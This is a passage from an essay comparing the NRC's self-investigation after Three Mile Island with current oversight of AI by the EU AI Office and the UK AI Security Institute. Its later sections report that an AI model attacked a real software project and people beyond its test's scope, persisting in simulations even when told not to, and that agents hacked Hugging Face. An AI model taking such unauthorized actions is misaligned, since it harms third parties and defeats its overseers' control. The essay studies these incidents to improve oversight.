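Moseley replied angrily that Gamble had received every draft and sat in on several discussions of the conclusions without raising these points. He said the memo had reached him when the report was already being printed, and that the changes would not have affected the conclusions anyway. Gamble responded in his testimony that he had missed most of those discussions because he was working on a separate inquiry by the Office of Inspector and Auditor into whether NRC inspectors had failed to report the explosion. The agency did therefore investigate its own staff, but it kept that inquiry apart from the main report, whose readers learned much more about the company's failures than about the NRC's.

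The licensing board hearing the restart case allowed only the criticisms that bore on a narrower issue, and *Modified Prefiled Testimony of David H. Gamble* (1984) dropped the charge about NRC employees.

The Justice Department also got little help in choosing between the reports. The NRC had given it both in March 1981, and prosecutors asked the Office of Inspector and Auditor to explain how the two reports differed. Gamble and a colleague sent back a list of topics and page numbers, saying they wanted the prosecutors to read the actual words.

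In late 1983 two congressmen, Udall and Edward Markey, asked what Rogovin's team had done with its interview of Harold Hartman, a former control room operator. Hartman had accused the company of falsifying tests that measured leaks from the reactor. A member of the team told the NRC's lawyers that he had written up the interview and given it to one of Rogovin's deputies. In 1984 the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over the leak tests.

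### What happened to the proposals

The NRC acted fairly quickly on the technical recommendations. In March 1980 it told Udall that it had considered all of the Rogovin Report's recommendations while drafting an action plan based on the accident's lessons. It had already planned to assign 296 staff and $99.9 million to such work in the 1981 budget year, with most of the money going to research. The licensing office was setting up a division for human factors, the study of how people use equipment and procedures, which addressed the complaint that the agency thought only about hardware. Novak, who had signed the unheeded 1978 note about emergency pumps, was to manage the office's work on operating reactors.

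The commissioners rejected the advice to stop processing construction permits while they considered reforms. They had only 11 active applications, all well advanced, and expected no new ones for a couple of years. Their decision was reasonable, since a pause would have changed little.

The proposals about who should run the NRC and who should check its work met more resistance. President Carter kept the five commissioners. His Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, which took effect that October, made the chairman the agency's principal executive officer and put the chairman in charge during emergencies. The executive director for operations reported to the chairman, while the commissioners kept control of policy, rules and formal decisions. This addressed much of the complaint that nobody managed the agency. It also preserved public disagreement at the top, since a single administrator would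 have sent the NRC's 1982 letter to Udall without the dissents that Gilinsky and Bradford attached as commissioners.

Congress never created the Nuclear Safety Board. Instead, in March 1980 Carter appointed a temporary Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee, chaired by Bruce Babbitt, the Arizona governor who had served on the Kemeny Commission. It advised the president and ended within about two years. The idea of an independent investigator came up again during the 1980s, but the NRC continued to do its own investigations. In 1982 it opened an Office of Investigations, where professional investigators looked into wrongdoing by companies, as Gamble had wanted. From 1985 it sent special teams to the most serious incidents, starting with the one at Davis-Besse. These teams were more independent than the inspectors responsible for the plant, but much less independent than the board would have been,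 because they consisted largely of NRC staff.

The new office for analyzing operating data addressed what had gone wrong more directly. The NRC had already created it when the Rogovin Report appeared, and its first director was Carl Michelson, whose warning about small leaks had not been acted on. The office reviewed event reports from all the country's nuclear plants and did not answer to the people who licensed or inspected those plants. In 1999 the NRC abolished it and divided its work among other offices.

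Three years later, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. An NRC task force concluded that the plant's owner, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. The NRC had closed the data office, whose job was to notice such problems, but the closure can't be the whole explanation because the corrosion had probably begun while the office still existed.

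The strongest internal check, a statutory inspector general, came last. In 1988 the GAO complained that the NRC had chosen an accused office to investigate itself, much as it had done after Three Mile Island. Congress created the position that year, to be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and it replaced the Office of Inspector and Auditor in 1989. The inspector general later examined the NRC's decision to let the Davis-Besse plant put off an inspection of the reactor lid for several weeks, and reported that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced it. The NRC's chairman disputed this. Moseley's group would probably not have published such a finding about its own colleagues. However, an inspector general mainly audits programs and investigates misconduct, and does not routinely check whether engineers have reviewed a license correctly, so the position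 covers only part of what Rogovin's team wanted from the board.

### The objection that nobody was hurt

Jack Devanney, an engineer who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, argues that the 1979 inquiries were not fully independent. He also criticizes them for treating an accident with no detectable harm to the public as intolerable.

Devanney has a point about independence in Rogovin's case, since many of the team came from the NRC. That would normally make a report too kind to the agency, but this one was severe. His worry makes more sense if the bias lay in shared assumptions about how much safety is enough. NRC staff and nuclear critics could agree that such an accident must never happen again without asking what preventing it would cost.

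The argument about harm is stronger against some of the later regulation than against the report's main findings. Losing track of easily obtained warnings that might have saved a reactor was a serious failure even if no one living nearby became ill. Rogovin's team also opposed a moratorium, so it was not treating every accident as a catastrophe.

### The NRC in 2025 and 2026

The NRC still has five commission seats, a strong chairman and an inspector general, but its independence from the White House has weakened. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant regulations to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, without giving a public reason. The president also chooses which commissioner is chairman, a power that has mattered more since Carter's reorganization gave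 the chairman so much authority.

In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026. He also told it to cut the independent committee of safety advisers to the minimum the law requires. In the order, he blamed the agency for excessive caution, which is close to Devanney's complaint and almost the reverse of what Rogovin's team found in 1980.

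The president can also remove the inspector general, which limits that office's independence. Trump dismissed inspectors general at more than a dozen agencies in January 2025.

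## What the case suggests for bodies that oversee AI, 2023 to 2026

At least two papers on AI risk draw on the Three Mile Island inquiries, but neither uses what the inquiries found about the NRC's reviews of itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites the Rogovin Report only for a detail about the control room, where a yellow maintenance tag covered lights that would have shown the operators that a valve in the emergency feedwater lines was closed. The tag illustrates the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. The example is an odd choice, since the Kemeny Commission thought the lack of feedwater had confused the operators without much affecting the outcome. The paper also recommends that regulators have independent staff and not rely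 on any one source of expertise, such as large companies, but it does not connect this advice to Rogovin's team, which had struggled with the same problem.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, cite the Kemeny Commission instead. Deviance is normalized when an organization breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and people gradually come to treat the breach as normal. The paper uses Three Mile Island mainly to show how a division of labor can keep information from the people who could act on it. To argue that independent oversight of AI is eroding, it relies more on the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw. They think AI companies are in a similar position, since the companies define, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

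Barkett and his colleagues also claim that in all their cases people raised concerns through the proper channels and the organization overruled them. This fits the space shuttle *Challenger*, another of their cases, better than it fits Three Mile Island. Israel's 1978 note about the emergency pumps went into the files at the NRC, and nobody there overruled it. Giving safety staff more authority helps when managers would reject a warning, but does little when nobody has read it. They also propose that organizations answer safety objections in writing, which would help in both cases.

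### Five questions about an overseer

The NRC's history suggests five questions to ask about a body that oversees AI, though Rogovin's team did not put them in this form.

- Who reviews the overseer? In 1979 the NRC's inspection office investigated an accident at a plant it had itself inspected.
- Can the reviewers question its staff and leaders under oath? Rogovin's team did this with all five commissioners.
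- Can they publish their findings without its approval? The commissioners gave up even an early look at the Rogovin Report to protect its independence.
- Must someone answer each recommendation by a deadline? The NRC did not act on the GAO's criticism of 1978.
- Can staff dissent safely? Creswell needed five months and two sympathetic commissioners to get a hearing.

Rogovin's own inquiry would not pass all five. Nobody had to answer its proposal for a Nuclear Safety Board by any date.

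### The European AI Office

European Union law requires a review of the EU's AI regulator. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them. It must evaluate how the AI Office is working by 2 August 2028 and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

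The fixed date is an advantage, because the review will take place whether or not there has been an accident, whereas the NRC's commissioners had to arrange theirs after one. But the European Commission will in effect be reviewing itself, since the AI Office is part of it. This is closer to the inspection office's review of itself in 1979 than to Rogovin's inquiry, although the Commission is much larger and could give the job to people with no connection to the AI Office.

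The Act requires the Commission to consider whether the office has enough powers and whether it needs an upgrade and more resources. These are sensible questions about a young regulator, but they concern what the office lacks more than what it has got wrong. An evaluator could answer them without examining any decision to leave a model on the market. A broader review, due by August 2029, must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix any problems with enforcement. That is closer to the structural questions that Rogovin's team asked.

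Other EU bodies provide some of what the Act leaves out. The European Court of Auditors can examine the AI Office's performance and publish its findings without the Commission's approval. It prints the Commission's reply to each recommendation and usually checks a few years later what the Commission has done about it. The European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of maladministration, and the Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry. None of them can take sworn testimony from Commission officials as Rogovin's team did from the NRC's commissioners.

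EU staff rules protect officials who report serious wrongdoing, and in some circumstances let them report it outside their own institution. These rules might not have helped an engineer like Israel, who wasn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing but had a technical opinion that deserved more attention than it got.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act to put more AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. Expanding the office's role would strengthen the case for an outside check on it.

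### The UK institute's investigation of itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models but is not a regulator. It is a research organization within a government department, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers. But AISI has had to investigate its own conduct, after an AI model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 against a real software project and people connected with it.

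The institute responded much faster than the NRC had. It stopped the test within about an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July, and a week later it published an account that was frank about its mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledged that the institute had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

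This compares well with Stello's briefing in August 1979, which left the NRC's own role to other inquiries. Still, the institute's account of itself slightly resembles the inspection office's "soundly based" judgment. The institute described itself as a capable organization with strong safety practices that had identified the behavior through its own procedures. That is true but incomplete. The behavior had begun on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic, and the software project's human maintainer, not the institute's employees or volunteers, stopped the malicious code by refusing to approve it.

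The institute did not say in that post who had judged the risk acceptable or whether any of its staff had objected, and an outside investigator would want to know both.

In October the institute published a second study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It covered only how failures of alignment, meaning failures of the model to act as its developers and users intended, had contributed to the incident. Stello had similarly narrowed his investigation to the company. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute had already published its own mistakes, but the narrow scope may have affected how the researchers presented one result.

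They recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Even after 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model continued the attack in every run. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They rightly found this concerning. But the model held back in the other 22 runs, and the institute had given it no such specific instruction in July. A simulation can't show how much difference a clear prohibition would have made in the real test. Still, someone investigating the institute instead of the model would probably have given those 22 runs more attention.

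Nobody outside the institute appears to have published a review of its conduct yet. Anthropic, which developed the model, made a separate assessment, but AISI (2026) described it as an alignment analysis, so it covered the model's conduct. The National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, helped the institute tighten its security, which the institute described as support, not an independent review. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made the changes it promised in August and could resume most of its testing.

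That leaves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. In August the institute planned to have METR do an independent review, and the two were still discussing its scope. In October the institute was giving METR the transcripts of the test. No METR review seems to have come out by early December, so the institute resumed most testing before any outsider had publicly judged what went wrong. The scope matters because transcripts show what the model did but not why the staff had left the internet connection open.

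Parliament's select committees could examine the institute. They can take evidence under oath, though they rarely do, and the government normally replies to their reports within two months. British law also protects employees who report dangers to health and safety, which might cover some staff who object to a risky test. Britain therefore has most of what it needs for a serious outside review of the institute, though someone would have to decide to hold one.

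### Incident reports and who reads them

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents, and the NRC's experience with unsorted event reports suggests that governments should decide early who will read them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, report to national authorities. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Reports of the same weakness could easily go to several agencies, with nobody comparing them.

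The EU defines an incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The stuck valves at Beznau and Davis-Besse did no such harm, yet they were among the most useful warnings before Three Mile Island. The UK institute's July test would probably fall outside the definition too, even if a company had run it in the EU, because the institute found no resulting harm. An office that also asked for reports of near misses would receive many more reports and need enough staff to sort them.

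Barkett and colleagues suggest copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report problems without blame. NASA runs it, so people do not have to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Barkett and colleagues call the system anonymous, but NASA's analysts can contact the person who filed a report to clarify it before removing the name. People might be harder to protect in an AI version, because there are only a few leading developers and a description of an unusual test could identify the company and perhaps even the team.

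Events in July 2026 show what an office that compared reports might do. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days that month. The METR investigation described in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. The UK institute's trouble began on 25 July. In the days between, a confidential report of the first case would have given such an office a reason to ask other testers how much access they were giving their agents. Asking might not have changed anything, since the institute regarded open internet access as common practice in such tests.

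### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

The NRC could refuse licenses, had its own engineers, and had inherited many years of records from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its main failure was making poor use of what it had. Many bodies that oversee AI have much less to work with.

The UK institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, when the administration dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). For a body in this position, weak capacity may be a bigger danger than complacency, because even alert staff can't test a model they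 don't have.

The AI Office has legal powers that the institute lacks, but it also needs people who understand the most advanced models. Barkett and his colleagues argue that this expertise builds up inside the companies, so the gap in expertise between companies and regulators widens as the technology advances. A regulator may then have to rely on a company's explanation of its own model, a risk that Rogovin's lawyers also faced with the NRC's staff.

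But complacency has not gone away. The institute seems to have been mildly complacent when it kept allowing internet access as models grew more capable. Barkett and his colleagues concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of organizational risks than the NRC was. That awareness did not prevent this mistake. The institute did acknowledge it within about a week, whereas warnings about the pressurizer went unheeded for years.

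They also concede that the evidence for their theory is incomplete. A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience, and an outsider often cannot tell which. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety information or moves by competitors. The same check could work for an overseer that relaxes its testing rules.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear power did. A 1971 warning about pressurizers still applied in 1979, but AI developers now replace models within months, so technical findings about one model may be out of date before an inquiry reports. Findings about management should last longer. AI incidents are easier to investigate in one respect, because researchers can often read a full transcript of what a model did and rerun the situation with one detail changed, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. Nobody could do that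 with the crew at Three Mile Island. But the people who set up a test leave no such transcript of their reasoning, so investigators still have to interview them.

### The costs of outside review

The argument for outside review is that an internal reviewer may find the right facts and then judge them too kindly, or lack the authority to make managers respond, as happened at the NRC. The best argument against it is that it can be slow, hard to staff and open to political abuse.

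Delay is the easiest of these to manage, because urgent repairs don't have to wait for the full inquiry. The Rogovin Report came out ten months after the accident, which would be a long time to leave a dangerous testing practice in place, but the NRC's licensing staff proposed changes within four months. The UK institute changed its tests in about two months. An organization that has fixed the obvious faults and gone back to work may have less patience for harder questions about its management, so a review should have a deadline from the start.

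Finding independent experts is harder. METR's investigation at OpenAI involved three people, one of them on contract from another research group, who worked on the company's premises over a total of six days. Rogovin's inquiry was far larger. METR stated that, beyond the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That is useful, but the team still depended on the company for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies, METR said it avoided language that would invite comparisons between them. It also wanted clearer standards for what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. One reader commented that METR was describing the limits of voluntary evaluation, which seems right.

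A METR review of the UK institute might avoid some of these problems, since the institute is not selling a model. But the field is small, and reviewers may hope to work with the people they are judging, much as the NRC employees on Rogovin's team expected to return to the agency. Bringing in investigators from aviation or nuclear safety would help. They would need technical advice about the models, but they could find out on their own who approved a risky test and whether anyone objected.

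Political misuse is the hardest risk to control, because somebody has to appoint the reviewers. A government that disliked an institute's findings could use an inquiry to discredit it, and a government close to the industry could choose reviewers who would go easy on a weak regulator. Having a legislature choose the reviewers, or at least approve them, would reduce this risk but not remove it. Publishing the evidence would also help, though reviewers of a cybersecurity test could not publish everything, since some transcripts may contain attack methods or private details about the people a model targeted.
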